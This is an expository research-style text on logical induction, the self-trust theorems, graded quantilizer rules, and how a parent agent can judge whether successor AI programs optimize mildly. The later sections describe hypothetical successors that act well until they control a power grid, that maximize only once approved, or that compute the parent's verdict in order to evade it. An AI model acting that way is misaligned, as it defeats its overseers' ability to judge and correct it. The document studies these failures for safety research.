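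The unconditional form is often easier to use. Suppose φₙ is the sampling claim for the nth successor, the confidence threshold is 0.95, and the parent gives an expected weight of 0.6 to the cases in which its later self is confident in φₙ. Then the cases in which its later self is confident and φₙ is true have an expected weight of at least 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and those in which it is confident and φₙ is false have at most 0.03. Both bounds hold up to an error that vanishes as n grows.

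The proof relies on αₙ having no false positives, meaning that αₙ is zero unless the day-m price Pₘ(φₙ) exceeds pₙ. On day m the inductor has a close estimate of this price, and Pₘ(φₙ) · αₙ is always at least pₙ · αₙ. In the limit, Pₘ(φₙ) · αₙ agrees with the day-m expectation of 1(φₙ) · αₙ, and Preemptive Learning again extends the result back to day n. The theorem is an inequality because Pₘ(φₙ) may be well above pₙ.

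Garrabrant and colleagues' 2017 paper compares this with what a purely deductive reasoner might want, which is a proof, for every φ, of "if I prove φ, then φ is true". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system that is strong enough, because a system that proved this statement for a contradiction would prove its own consistency. A parent that accepted only proofs therefore could not adopt the general rule that whatever it later proves is true. Self-Trust replaces proof with high confidence, and truth with a probability of at least about p. Even then, the theorem would be false if the threshold were sharp.

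### A sentence about its own later price

For every n, Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence φₙ that means "my later self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5", where the later self is the inductor on day m. The lemma is the standard method for constructing self-referential sentences.

Suppose a sentence says that its own price will be below 0.5. Traders buy it when the price is clearly below 0.5, since it is then true, and sell it when the price is clearly above. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a sentence tends to the threshold it mentions. They compare the inductor to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner and asks about the claim "you will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow". Being confident in the claim makes it less likely to be true, while doubting it has the opposite effect, so the person's probability ends up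 so close to 80% that they can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

Preemptive Learning implies that the price of φₙ is also close to 0.5 on day n. Self-Trust therefore fails if its graded indicator is replaced with the plain event that the later price is at least 0.5. This event is by definition the negation of φₙ, so its probability tends to 0.5, and the probability that it occurs and φₙ is true tends to 0. The sharp version of the theorem would require the latter probability to be at least about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

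The 2017 paper calls the sharp version "false and undesirable". It is undesirable because someone who learns that the later price is at least 0.5 can correctly deduce that φₙ is false, and the sharp version would rule out this deduction.

The graded version holds because the later price is so close to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5 and a width of 0.01, a later price of 0.50001 makes φₙ false, but this case has a weight of only 0.001. Both sides of the inequality tend to zero as n grows, and the theorem holds. With a threshold of 0.49 and a width of 0.005, a later price near 0.5 has full weight whether it is above or below 0.5. The left side is then close to the present price of φₙ, about 0.5, and the right side is about 0.49, so the theorem holds again. The inductor gives φₙ a very low probability conditional on the later price being exactly 0.5, but a probability of about 0.5 conditional only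 on the later price being extremely close to 0.5.

The 2017 paper explains the difference by how precisely the present self can see the later self's beliefs. With perfect precision, the present self would know which side of 0.5 the later price falls on, which the later self cannot reliably work out. The present self could then do better than the later self and would have no reason to defer to it. An inductor's knowledge of its own *current* prices is limited in the same way. It can become nearly certain that a price lies between two bounds only if the price is inside them by some margin, which may shrink over time.

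The 2017 paper states only No Expected Net Update and Self-Trust, and refers to the 2016 paper for proofs. Its version of Self-Trust is slightly narrower because it requires efficiently computable thresholds, while the 2016 version allows any price-generable thresholds. With the 2016 version, a parent can set the threshold 0.05 above its current probability for φₙ and ask what it should believe now, given that its later probability will exceed that threshold.

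### Three limits on the promise

All four theorems hold only in the limit. They rule out a gap of fixed size between the parent's present expectation and its expected later expectation only if that gap recurs infinitely often, so the two may still be far apart on the day the parent decides.

The agreement also holds only in present expectation. Suppose φₙ is the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7, with the digit becoming more remote as n grows, and that the inductor has computed the digit by day m. On day n, the price of φₙ is about 10%, and so is the inductor's expectation of the day-m price, but the actual day-m price will be close to 0 or 1. No Expected Net Update holds even though hardly any later price is near 10%. Both sides of each formula are the parent's estimates on day n, so their agreement makes the parent consistent but not necessarily correct. Other theorems address calibration,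 which is whether the parent's probabilities match the frequency of truth over many successors.

The parent's imprecise access to its later beliefs matters less for an ordinary sampling claim, whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's probability for it. The parent loses only some cases near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.99 and a width of 0.005, for instance, a later probability of 0.991 has a weight of only 0.2.

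But a successor's code can make the claim self-referential. Suppose the parent's later self will run a program that quantilizes if its price on day m for "I will quantilize on day m" is below 0.5, and maximizes otherwise. Like φₙ, the claim is then true exactly when its price on day m is below 0.5. In a sequence of such cases, the price tends to 0.5 on both day n and day m, so the later self never becomes confident either way. Self-Trust with a threshold of 0.95 still holds, but both sides of its inequality tend to zero, so it gives the parent no reason to accept or reject the program.

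## Judging a later self that will quantilize

The parent's later self is the easiest successor to judge. Suppose the parent faces the nth in a series of decisions on day n and puts it off until day m = f(n). The same inductor, having computed for longer, will then choose from a fixed list of k actions. The utility of action i is a logically uncertain variable Xᵢ between 0 and 1, and uᵢ = Eₘ(Xᵢ) is the later self's estimate of it.

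The parent judges whether the later self's density ratio will stay within 1/q and whether its choice will be as good as the later self believes. The parent can check the density ratio bound just by reading the later self's decision rule, but it has to rely on self-trust to predict how good the choice will be.

### A quantile rule without jumps

An ordinary quantilizer sorts actions by estimated utility, so a small change in the estimates can make its probabilities jump. With two equally likely actions and q = 1/2, the quantilizer always takes the one with the higher estimate. If the estimates are 0.500 and 0.501, a change of 0.002 in one of them can move all the probability from one action to the other. The self-trust theorems require weights that vary continuously with prices, so they don't apply to these probabilities.

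A graded rule avoids the jump. It uses the continuous threshold indicator to give each action a membership score

sᵢ = Ind_δ(uᵢ > c),

where c is a cutoff, so the score rises from 0 to 1 as the estimate goes from c to c + δ. The later self then takes action i with probability

wᵢ = γᵢ·sᵢ / max(q, Σγⱼ·sⱼ).

If these probabilities add up to less than 1, a null action, such as doing nothing, gets the rest.

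Since sᵢ is at most 1 and the denominator is at least q, wᵢ is at most γᵢ/q. So the density ratio is at most 1/q for every action except the null action, however bad the estimates are. The bound holds every day, not only in the limit, and the parent can see it from the formula.

The null action can exceed the ratio. Suppose there are four equally likely actions, q = 1/2, and only one action scores above 0, with a score of 1. The later self takes that action with probability 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and does nothing the rest of the time, even if γ never does nothing. The bound on expected cost still holds if the null action has no cost, as may be the case for a program that drafts emails. If the null action does have a cost, as it would for a program steering a car, the parent must add half of that cost to the bound.

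The cutoff c can be fixed, or it can move with the estimates so that no probability is left over. Let t be the highest value for which the actions with estimates of at least t have a total base probability of at least q. Each set of actions with a total base probability of at least q has a lowest estimate, and t is the highest of these. Minimums and maximums vary continuously, so t doesn't jump when two actions swap places in the ranking. If c = t − δ, every action whose estimate is at least t scores 1, so the total Σγⱼ·sⱼ is at least q and the later self never needs the null action.

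The graded rule can be milder than an ordinary quantilizer. In the earlier example with q = 0.01, the best action had a base probability of 0.004 and the runner-up had 0.02. If no other estimate comes within δ of the runner-up's, these two actions score 1 and the rest score 0. The graded rule then chooses them with probabilities 1/6 and 5/6, while the quantilizer chose them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The graded rule's maximum density ratio is 1/0.024, or about 42, compared with 100 for the quantilizer.

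The parent must also check that the rule is price-generable, meaning that an efficient, continuous formula can compute it from the inductor's prices up to that day. Garrabrant and colleagues build such formulas from prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maximums and the operation 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. These are enough for the graded rule because each estimate uᵢ is an average of m prices, min(a, b) equals −max(−a, −b), and 1/max(q, x) equals 1/q times 1/max(1, x/q).

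The formula must also identify which decision is due on day m. If f is strictly increasing, at most one decision is due each day, and a program can find n by trying every number below m.

### Does selecting on estimates lead to disappointment?

Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who take unbiased estimates at face value and choose accordingly should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The errors are as often negative as positive, but an option with a large positive error is more likely to have the highest estimate. A quantilizer also selects on estimates, though less strictly,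 so the parent might worry that its later self will overrate whatever it picks.

The usual remedy is to adjust each estimate for what is known about the options in general. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and an overlapping article from the following year both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this kind of adjustment.

For example, suppose the true values of three options are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. The best guess for an option's value is then half its raw estimate. The highest of the three raw estimates averages about 1.2, and that option's true value averages about 0.6. Someone who halves the estimates before choosing has no reason to expect disappointment.

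In the limit, a logical inductor expects its later estimates to behave like these adjusted ones. The published theorems don't mention quantilizers, so what follows is a derivation from them. It applies No Expected Net Update under Conditionals to one action at a time, using the later self's probability of taking the action as the weight:

Eₙ("Xᵢ·wᵢ") ≈ₙ Eₙ("uᵢ·wᵢ").

The theorem allows a weight to depend on any of the day's prices, so wᵢ can depend on the estimates of all the actions. This matters because whether the later self takes an action depends on how that action's estimate compares with the others.

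The next step is to add these formulas up over all the actions. The null action is included, since its probability is 1 minus the sum of the others and is therefore also price-generable. By a theorem called Linearity of Expectation, the inductor's expectation of a sum agrees in the limit with the sum of its expectations. Let V = Σwᵢ·Xᵢ be the true utility of the later self's choice, averaged over its random draw, and let A = Σwᵢ·uᵢ be what the later self thinks the choice is worth. Then

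Eₙ(V) ≈ₙ Eₙ(A).

So in the limit, the parent expects the choice to be worth as much as its later self will estimate. It therefore expects no systematic disappointment from choosing options by their estimated value.

The derivation assumes that the same inductor acts on day m and follows the graded rule, that f is strictly increasing, and that the number of actions is fixed. The utilities must have definite values between 0 and 1, whether or not the later self takes the action. Their formulas must form efficiently computable sequences, and the base probabilities must also be quick to compute. The result does not depend on the size of q, so it would also hold for a later self that came as close to maximizing as continuity allows. "Utility" here means the stated utility function, and for harms which that function leaves out, the parent still relies on the density ratio and the base distribution.

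### An example with four actions

Suppose q = 1/2, four actions are equally likely under γ, and the later self estimates their values at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The two best actions make up half of γ's probability, so t = 0.7. With δ = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.6, and the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The later self takes each of the two best actions with probability 0.25/0.5 = 1/2. By its own estimates, its choice has an expected value of (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8, compared with 0.55 for a draw from the base distribution γ.

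On day n the parent may not know which action will get which estimate. If it considers every order equally likely, it expects each action to be worth 0.55, so it can't do better than 0.55 by choosing today, but it expects 0.8 from waiting. Each action has a one-in-four chance of getting the estimate 0.9 and a one-in-four chance of getting 0.7, and in both cases its weight is 1/2. The expected product of estimate and weight is therefore 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.2. By the theorem, the expected product of *true utility* and weight is also about 0.2 for each action, so the four actions together contribute about 0.8.

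This is only an average, so the action that the later self rates at 0.9 may turn out to be worth 0.3. The parent has no reason to expect bad surprises to be more frequent or larger than good ones.

If the two sides of the formula differ on a particular day by at most ε for each of the four actions, the totals differ by at most 4ε, plus any error from linearity. With ε = 0.01 and no error from linearity, a parent that predicts a later appraisal of 0.8 expects a true utility between 0.76 and 0.84. The four errors would all have to go in the same direction and average 0.0625 to cancel the whole advantage of 0.25 over the base distribution.

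These errors are in the products, so they are smaller than the errors in the estimates. Each action has an expected weight of 0.25, so an error of 0.01 in its product means that the parent expects the later self to misjudge the action by 0.04, on average, when it takes that action. If the later self misjudges every action by 0.04 in the same direction, it also misjudges its choice as a whole by 0.04, because the probabilities add up to 1.

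### An action that depends on the cutoff

The derivation fails for a later self with a sharp cutoff. Suppose q = 1/2 and there are two equally likely actions, one safe and one self-referential. The safe action is certain to be worth 0.5. The self-referential action is worth 1 if the later self's estimate of it is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a formula for such a utility. The later self always takes the action with the higher estimate, and takes the self-referential one if the estimates tie.

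The estimate of the self-referential action tends to 0.5, just as the price of a sentence about its own price tends to the threshold it mentions. For large n, the parent thinks the estimate is about equally likely to fall below 0.5 or to be at least 0.5. If it is below 0.5, the later self takes the safe action and gets 0.5. If it is 0.5 or more, the later self takes the self-referential action and gets nothing. The later self thinks its choice is worth about 0.5 in both cases, but the parent expects only about 0.25, and the gap doesn't shrink as n grows.

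The graded rule closes this gap. With δ = 0.01 and both estimates very close to 0.5, both actions score nearly 1, whichever has the higher estimate, so the later self takes each about half the time. The parent expects each action to be worth about 0.5, so it expects about 0.5 from the choice, as its later self does.

A sharp cutoff matters much less when utilities don't depend on the estimates in this way. A sharp rule that scores an action 1 if its estimate is at least t, and 0 otherwise, differs from the graded rule only when some estimate is less than δ below t. If the parent gives this a probability of 1%, the sharp rule's expected disappointment is at most about 0.02 in the limit, since A − V always lies between −1 and 1. In the self-referential example, an estimate is normally this close to the cutoff.

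### When the list of actions grows

If there are four actions and the error for each shrinks to zero, the total error also shrinks to zero. The total may not shrink to zero if the number of actions grows. For example, if there are n actions on day n and each contributes an error of 1/n, the individual errors shrink to zero but the total stays at 1.

The parent can avoid this by treating the whole choice as one quantity. Garrabrant and colleagues prove many of their theorems for *bounded combinations*, which are weighted sums of logically uncertain variables. The number of terms may grow from day to day, but the absolute values of the coefficients must never total more than a fixed number. The later self's probabilities always add up to 1, so its choice is a bounded combination however long the list is.

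For a growing list, the derivation starts on day m, when the probabilities wᵢ are known numbers. The later self's expectation of V agrees, in the limit, with the weighted sum of its estimates, which is A. Preemptive Learning, which also holds for bounded combinations, extends this agreement back to day n. The parent then has one vanishing error for the whole choice instead of n separate ones.

The formula for the weights must still list all the actions in time polynomial in m. If m = 2ⁿ, the list can grow exponentially with n, but it can't include all 2ᵐ plans of m steps with two options at each step. The moving cutoff also becomes impractical for long lists, because each new action doubles the number of sets to check. A fixed cutoff avoids this, although it may leave some probability for the null action.

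### Actions the later self never takes

The derivation treats Xᵢ as the utility that action i would have, whether or not the later self takes it. This works if the utility comes from a definite calculation, such as a simulation that accepts any action as input. The inductor can run the simulation afterwards and learn how good the rejected actions would have been. But the simulation assumes that the world responds only to the action. Suppose a trading partner has already predicted the later self's choice by running a copy of its program. Changing the action in the simulation would leave the partner's prediction unchanged, even though the partner would have made a different prediction if the program chose differently.

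Without such a calculation, the inductor has to consider what would happen if the later self took an action that its program may rule out. Garrabrant and colleagues call such questions *counterpossible*, because they concern what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In 1993, they write, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. Once the theorem had been proved, its falsity implied everything, including 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues expect an inductor's answers to such questions to be reasonable while a proof is far off, but they cannot guarantee this. An agent that compares actions by imagining its own program giving different outputs depends on these answers.

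Randomness helps with the actions that the later self might take. If the deductive process doesn't reveal the random bits in advance, the inductor assigns a probability of about wᵢ to "the later self takes action i", so it can condition on that sentence, although less reliably when wᵢ is small. For an action outside the top group, wᵢ is 0 and the problem remains.

The derivation can't reveal mistakes about actions the later self never takes. In the four-action example, suppose the action with an estimate of 0.2 is really worth 1, and the other estimates are right. The later self never takes this action, so it contributes 0 to both sides of the formula. The later self gets the 0.8 it expects, although with a correct estimate it would have got 0.95. Without a simulation, it may keep underrating similar actions because it never sees what they lead to. It has a chance to discover its overestimates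 because it acts on them. The absence of expected disappointment therefore doesn't show that the later self has found the best actions.

### A later self that has forgotten something

The theorems compare an inductor with its own continuation, which can gain information but never loses it. Each day's output from the deductive process includes everything from earlier days, and traders can use the whole history of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some of the basic sentences could describe bits in a webcam image, so that one inductor would learn from both observation and deduction.

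The parent can't rely on self-trust if its later self will have lost information. In the four-action example, suppose the parent has read a warning that the action its later self will rate at 0.9 is worth only 0.1. By day m, the later self will have deleted the warning to save memory. It will think its choice is worth 0.8, but the parent expects (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4. A logical inductor couldn't keep making this mistake, because a trader could buy the action's utility at 10 cents before each deletion and sell it at 90 cents afterwards. But an agent that deletes part of its memory and runs the same algorithm on the rest doesn't continue the same market, so the theorems don't apply to it.

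Forgetting can also make the later self do worse without causing any disappointment. Suppose the parent already rates the four actions at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, but its later self will have forgotten everything that distinguishes them. The later self will rate each at 0.55, take each a quarter of the time, and get the 0.55 it expects. The parent could get 0.8 by applying the same rule today, so it shouldn't wait.

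## Judging a successor that is a different program

Suppose the parent hands its decisions to a program that makes its own estimates, and the program reports a 99% probability that it will stay within the density ratio. The self-trust theorems give the parent no reason to believe this report. Garrabrant and colleagues prove them for an inductor and its own later prices, and the proofs don't work for another program's estimates.

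The trade behind Expected Future Expectations shows why. It works because, on day m, a bundle that pays X and a bundle that pays the inductor's own expectation of X have nearly the same market price. This can fail if the second bundle instead pays the successor's day-m estimate of X. If that estimate is 0.9 and the parent's market prices X at 0.3, the first bundle trades at 30 cents and the second at 90, and no trader can profit just by swapping them. The parent can keep expecting this gap forever, for instance because the successor estimates everything at 0.9.

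The gap can persist even if the successor is another logical inductor. The criterion allows two inductors to disagree in the limit about a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so one may settle on a probability of 0.2 and the other on 0.7. The theorems also apply to the inductor as a mathematical object. If a hardware fault corrupts the parent's computer, the output on day m may differ from the inductor's prices, and the "later self" is then a different program too.

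*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) describes Total Trust, a condition from philosophy for deferring to someone else, which Dorst and colleagues proposed in 2021. An agent totally trusts an expert if, for any quantity X and threshold t, the agent's expectation of X exceeds t given that the expert's estimate exceeds t. This is close to Self-Trust, with the expert in place of the later self. Every logical inductor provably satisfies Self-Trust, but Total Trust is only a definition, so the parent still needs a reason to defer to a particular successor.

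The parent has to judge the successor without having predicted everything it will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the *Vingean Principle*, which requires a theory of trust to allow for agents whose actions the trusting agent can't predict. Trust therefore has to rest on more abstract properties. A limit on the density ratio is such a property, since the parent may be able to establish it without knowing which action the successor will take.

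### Using the parent's later prices

The parent's self-trust can extend to a different program that takes its estimates from the parent's day-m prices. If the program provably computes its action probabilities from those prices by the graded rule, the earlier result for the later self still applies, however different the code looks, because an inductor learns to treat two descriptions of a number alike if the axioms prove them equal. But someone has to run the parent's inductor up to day m, which may be far too slow.

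Part of the result still applies to a fast successor that makes its own estimates. This can be derived under the same assumptions about utilities and the list of actions as for the later self. If a program can compute the successor's action probabilities wᵢ for day m in time polynomial in m, they are price-generable even if they jump, because a formula can ignore the prices. No Expected Net Update under Conditionals then applies as before, but it uses the *parent's* later estimates, so the parent expects the successor's choice to be worth about as much as it expects to estimate on day m. If the successor values its choice at 0.9 and the parent expects to value it at 0.6 on day m, the parent should value it at about 0.6 now. If the parent is sure that the successor's estimates will be within 0.05 of its own later ones, it expects the choice to fall short of the successor's estimate by at most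 about 0.05.

Self-Trust also applies to sentences about any program, so the parent can rely on its own later confidence that a successor is mild. But the parent needs some basis for that confidence, and if it can't analyse the successor, the only basis may be the successor's track record.

### Calibration and bias

If every sampling claim in an efficiently computable sequence is true, the probability the parent assigns them tends to 1. For successors that sometimes fail, Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about frequencies. On day i, the parent judges the claim φᵢ, "this successor's choice kept within the density ratio". The theorems require each φᵢ to be decidable and the sequence of them to be efficiently computable.

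*Recurring Calibration* concerns the days on which the price falls in some range, say between 0.94 and 0.96. Days near the edges of the range count only in part, as with the continuous threshold indicator, and the total count must grow without limit. If the fraction of true claims on these days converges, its limit is in the range. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still has a *limit point* in the range, meaning a number that it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often, though it may be elsewhere most of the time.

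Calibration is a weak property. Suppose half of the successors come from a workshop whose programs always keep within the ratio, and the other half from a workshop whose programs do so 90% of the time. A parent that gives every successor a 0.95 probability of keeping within the ratio is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores an easily noticed difference between the workshops.

*Recurring Unbiasedness* excludes this. It allows any price-generable weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The bias up to day n is

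Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

with both sums running from day 1 to day n. The theorem is that 0 is a limit point of the bias, so if the bias converges, it converges to 0. In the example, weights that count only the reliable workshop give a constant bias of 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, which a logical inductor can't have.

To see why, suppose the bias stays below zero by a fixed margin from some day on, so that successors are more reliable than their prices imply. A trader can buy small amounts of each φᵢ, in proportion to wᵢ, until its purchases add up to one share. If it starts late enough and buys slowly enough, it makes a profit whenever it stops. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor can't keep offering such opportunities, and the same argument rules out a bias that stays above zero by a fixed margin. The bias may still swing between positive and negative, but it has to pass close to zero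 each time, because each new day changes a running average less than the previous day did.

This trader has to commit its money before it knows the results. If the bias swings, the trader may finish buying at a bad moment, so the theorem guarantees only a limit point.

### A sensible reasoner with a terrible record

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate such swings with a sequence they call *clusters*, whose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in the kth group are equivalent to the claim that one particular digit of π is even. The Ackermann function gives the digit's position, and it grows so fast that nobody can compute the later digits in time. A sensible reasoner gives each sentence a probability of 50%. Another of their theorems implies that a logical inductor will learn to do the same, provided it has no way to predict the digits.

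The tenth group contains a billion sentences, and the nine before it contain about 111 million in total. If the tenth digit is even, all billion sentences are true, and the reasoner gives each one 50%. By the end of the group, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true. If the thirteenth digit is odd, the thirteenth group adds a trillion false sentences, and by its end at most 10% of all the sentences so far are true. The reasoner looks well calibrated only on the rare days when the share of true sentences crosses 50%, even though it never had a better probability to give.

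Successors may well come in clusters too. Suppose the parent launches a billion copies of a program that all use the same sampling code. If the code is sound, every copy is mild, and if it is faulty, none may be. A parent that can't tell whether the code is sound, and so gives each copy a 50% probability of being mild, will have a bad record either way. A parent that gives each copy 99% for no good reason will have an excellent record if the code happens to be sound. When judging the parent's probabilities, the billion copies therefore count as little more than one trial.

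### Results before the next judgement

The reasoner in the clusters example does badly because the results come too late. If it could settle the first sentence of a group before judging the second, it could get the rest right.

*Unbiasedness From Feedback* requires that the weights be positive only on certain judgement days f(1), f(2), f(3), …, where f is a strictly increasing deferral function. A program must also be able to determine, in time proportional to f(n+1), whether the claim judged on day f(n) is true, so that the result is in before the next judgement. The bias then *converges* to 0, whether or not the frequency of true claims converges.

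The proof uses a trader that reinvests its winnings. It starts with a dollar and puts only a small fraction ε of its wealth into each claim, so it can't lose more than that dollar. It sells on the next judgement day, when the price is close to the truth. Up to a constant, the logarithm of its wealth is at least ε·W·(−bias − 2ε), where W is the total weight so far. With ε = 0.01 and a bias of −0.03, that is W/10,000. Ignoring the constant, the lower bound on its wealth is about $2.70 after 10,000 fully weighted judgements and $22,000 after 100,000. The trader is rich whenever the bias is this large and W is high, even if the bias later recovers. A bias that returned to −0.03 infinitely often would therefore let it exploit the market.

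Whether the sampling claim meets the condition depends on how quickly someone can check it. The obvious way is to run the successor on every string of random bits. Suppose each run takes a bounded time and the successor judged on day f(n) uses n random bits. The check then takes about 2ⁿ runs, so judgement days at f(n) = 2ⁿ are far enough apart. The parent gets only 19 judgement days in its first million days. If the successor instead uses as many random bits as the day's number, such as 16 bits on day 16, the judgement days might be 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

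The formal condition can also be met when feedback is impossible in practice. If every successor uses 200 random bits, each check takes 2²⁰⁰ runs and would never finish. That number is the same every time, so it counts as a constant in the theorem, which therefore allows a judgement every day. Feedback is realistic for successors that use very few random bits or whose code permits a short proof.

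### What one action reveals

Watching what the successor does takes much less computation than running it on every random string, but one action is only a single draw from the distribution that the sampling claim describes. That action refutes the claim outright only if it has probability zero under γ.

Suppose the parent thinks a successor is equally likely to be a maximizer or a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and knows that the highest-ranked action has probability 0.004 under γ. The maximizer always takes this action, and the quantilizer takes it with probability 0.4. Seeing the action raises the parent's probability for the maximizer from 50% to only about 71%. If the action had probability 0.01 or more under γ, the quantilizer would always take it too, and seeing it would leave the parent's probability at 50%.

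A longer list of actions doesn't necessarily help the parent tell a maximizer from a quantilizer. With a million equally likely actions, the quantilizer picks one of the top 10,000 at random. If the parent could name the maximizer's choice in advance, seeing the successor take that action would favour the maximizer hypothesis by 10,000 to 1. But if the parent knows only that the maximizer's choice is somewhere in the top 10,000, and considers each of those actions equally likely, then seeing any of them favours neither hypothesis.

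Repeated observations can test limits on kinds of action that the parent has named beforehand. If γ launches a program with probability 0.0002 and q = 0.01, a mild successor does so with probability at most 0.02. It is known at once whether a successor launched a program, so feedback arrives in time if the deductive process includes these observations. A long-run rate of 0.05 would show that the successors exceed the limit on average. A rate of 0.01 would be consistent with mildness, but the successors might still exceed the limit for some other kind of action.

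### One failure in ten thousand

Even with perfect feedback, a small average bias doesn't rule out the failures that matter most. Suppose the parent gives every sampling claim a probability of 1, and one in 10,000 is false. Its bias is only 0.0001, but this failure rate doubles the earlier bound on expected cost, which was 0.0001 with no false claims. If ten in 10,000 are false, the bias is still only 0.001, but the bound is eleven times the original.

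The parent could track the excess instead of a yes-or-no claim, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove versions of both unbiasedness theorems for quantities. But rare violations still have little effect on the average.

Failures can even continue forever without affecting the limit, if they become increasingly rare. If they occur only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the parent's overall bias tends to 0 even if it gives every claim a probability of 1. Weights that count only those days reveal the mistake, and if results arrive in time, the average price on those days must fall to 0. If no efficient method can predict the days of failure, no such weights exist.

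Worse, the parent may care most about a single occasion. For example, a successor might behave well until it first controls a power grid, and then fail. The parent may be able to recognize that occasion easily, but weights that count only that occasion add up to 1. The theorems require an infinite total, so they don't limit how wrong the parent can be about it. Rehearsals could supply more cases, but only if the successor behaves in them as it would on the real occasion.

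### A successor that reacts to the verdict

The parent's judgement can also change the behaviour it is trying to predict. Suppose the parent approves the nth successor if its day-n price for "the nth successor will keep within the density ratio" is at least 0.95, and otherwise keeps that successor in a minor, supervised role. If each successor stays mild when rejected and maximizes when approved, the claim is true exactly when its day-n price is below 0.95.

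The price tends to the pass mark of 0.95 by *Paradox Resistance*, Garrabrant and colleagues' result on sentences about their own prices.

Every successor that the parent approves is a maximizer, even though the parent gives each one a probability of about 95% of being mild. Recurring Unbiasedness implies that the fraction of mild successors has a limit point at 0.95. When the fraction is near that value, about 950 of every 1,000 successors so far were mild and rejected, and about 50 were maximizers and approved. The price is right on average but badly wrong for every successor that the parent puts in charge. Weights that counted only the approved successors would reveal this error, but price-generable weights can't have the sharp cut-off at 0.95 that this would require.

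Raising the pass mark to 0.99 moves the price to 0.99. The parent then approves fewer successors, but all the ones it approves are still maximizers. A higher mark would work if successors reacted to the number 0.95 rather than to the parent's verdict, because the price would stay near 0.95 and the parent would eventually approve none of them.

The opposite kind of successor is mild only if the parent approves it. A price near 1 then makes the claim that the successor is mild true, and a price near 0 makes it false, so traders gain nothing by moving the price away from either value. The parent might therefore reject a whole line of successors that would have been mild if approved.

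In both cases, the parent can avoid the problem by instead judging the claim "given the input 'approved', this program keeps within the density ratio". The truth of this claim depends on what the program does with that input, not on the parent's verdict. The probability the inductor assigns to it tends to 0 for successors that maximize once approved, and to 1 for those that are mild once approved.

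A successor could bring the paradox back by computing the parent's price for the new claim and optimizing mildly only if that price is below the pass mark. The parent can make this harder by keeping its prices out of the successor's input and setting a time limit too short for the successor to compute them.

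## Whether the parent will choose a mild successor

A parent that can recognize a mild successor may still not choose one. Its choice depends on how it ranks the candidates, and it may rank a successor that optimizes harder above a mild one.

Research on *tiling* studies such preferences. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them in its successors, so the properties repeat like tiles on a floor. Demski and colleagues define trust similarly: one agent trusts a later agent, relative to a particular list of possible modifications, if it doesn't prefer to make any of them to the later agent. Mildness would tile if a quantilizing parent, free to pick any successor, had no reason to pick anything but another quantilizer.

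The tiling results found so far concern maximizers, but their proofs are still useful here because they show where the argument depends on an agent's rule for choosing actions.

### Carrying on as oneself

In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents that reason by logical induction. The agent takes action 0 or 1 each day, and its utility is a computable function of the infinite sequence of its actions. Early actions largely settle the utility, so later choices matter less and less. The theorem rescales the utility each day so that the options don't all look equal in the limit.

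The agent takes action 0 if it expects at least as much from "0 now, then whatever I do later" as from "1 now, then whatever I do later", and takes action 1 otherwise. The theorem assumes that traders have a list of the agent's past actions. Without it, an efficient trader might never find the sentences that describe the agent's actual situation, because the number of possible histories doubles every day.

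Let b₁, b₂, … be a sequence of actions that an efficient program can write out in advance. By the theorem, in the limit, the agent expects to do at least as well by continuing to choose its own actions as by following this sequence for a fixed number of steps and then resuming its own choices.

The main assumption is that the agent is, in some sense, competent about situations it never got into. For every possible history of the last few steps, including ones it didn't choose, its expectation for "whatever I do next" must converge to its expectation for the specific action it would take. An efficiently computable function must also bound the rate of convergence.

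Write M for the agent's own later choices. For a single step, the assumption lets the agent replace "whatever I do" with its specific action, and the action rule guarantees that it expects at least as much from this action as from b₁. So it expects at least as much from M as from "b₁, then M". For two steps, let a be the action that the agent would take on day t+1 after b₁. The chain is then

Eₜ(b₁, M) ≈ Eₜ("Eₜ₊₁(b₁, M)") ≈ Eₜ("Eₜ₊₁(b₁, a, M)") ≳ Eₜ("Eₜ₊₁(b₁, b₂, M)") ≈ Eₜ(b₁, b₂, M).

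The first and last links follow from Expected Future Expectations, and the second follows from the competence assumption. The inequality follows from the action rule, by which tomorrow's agent picks a because it expects at least as much from a as from b₂. Repeating the argument extends the result to any fixed number of steps, but not to a number that grows with t.

Some environments violate the competence assumption. Suppose the agent has two actions, and the environment simulates the agent and assigns a payoff of 0 to the action the agent takes and 1 to the other. The agent then expects 0 from "whatever I do", but about 0.5 from each specific action, because it thinks it is equally likely to take either.

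The theorem also compares the agent only with rivals whose actions an efficient program can write out without seeing the inductor's future prices. A later maximizer and a later quantilizer both use those prices, so the theorem covers neither as a rival. An agent that trusts only what it can simulate in full avoids most of the problem that the Vingean Principle describes.

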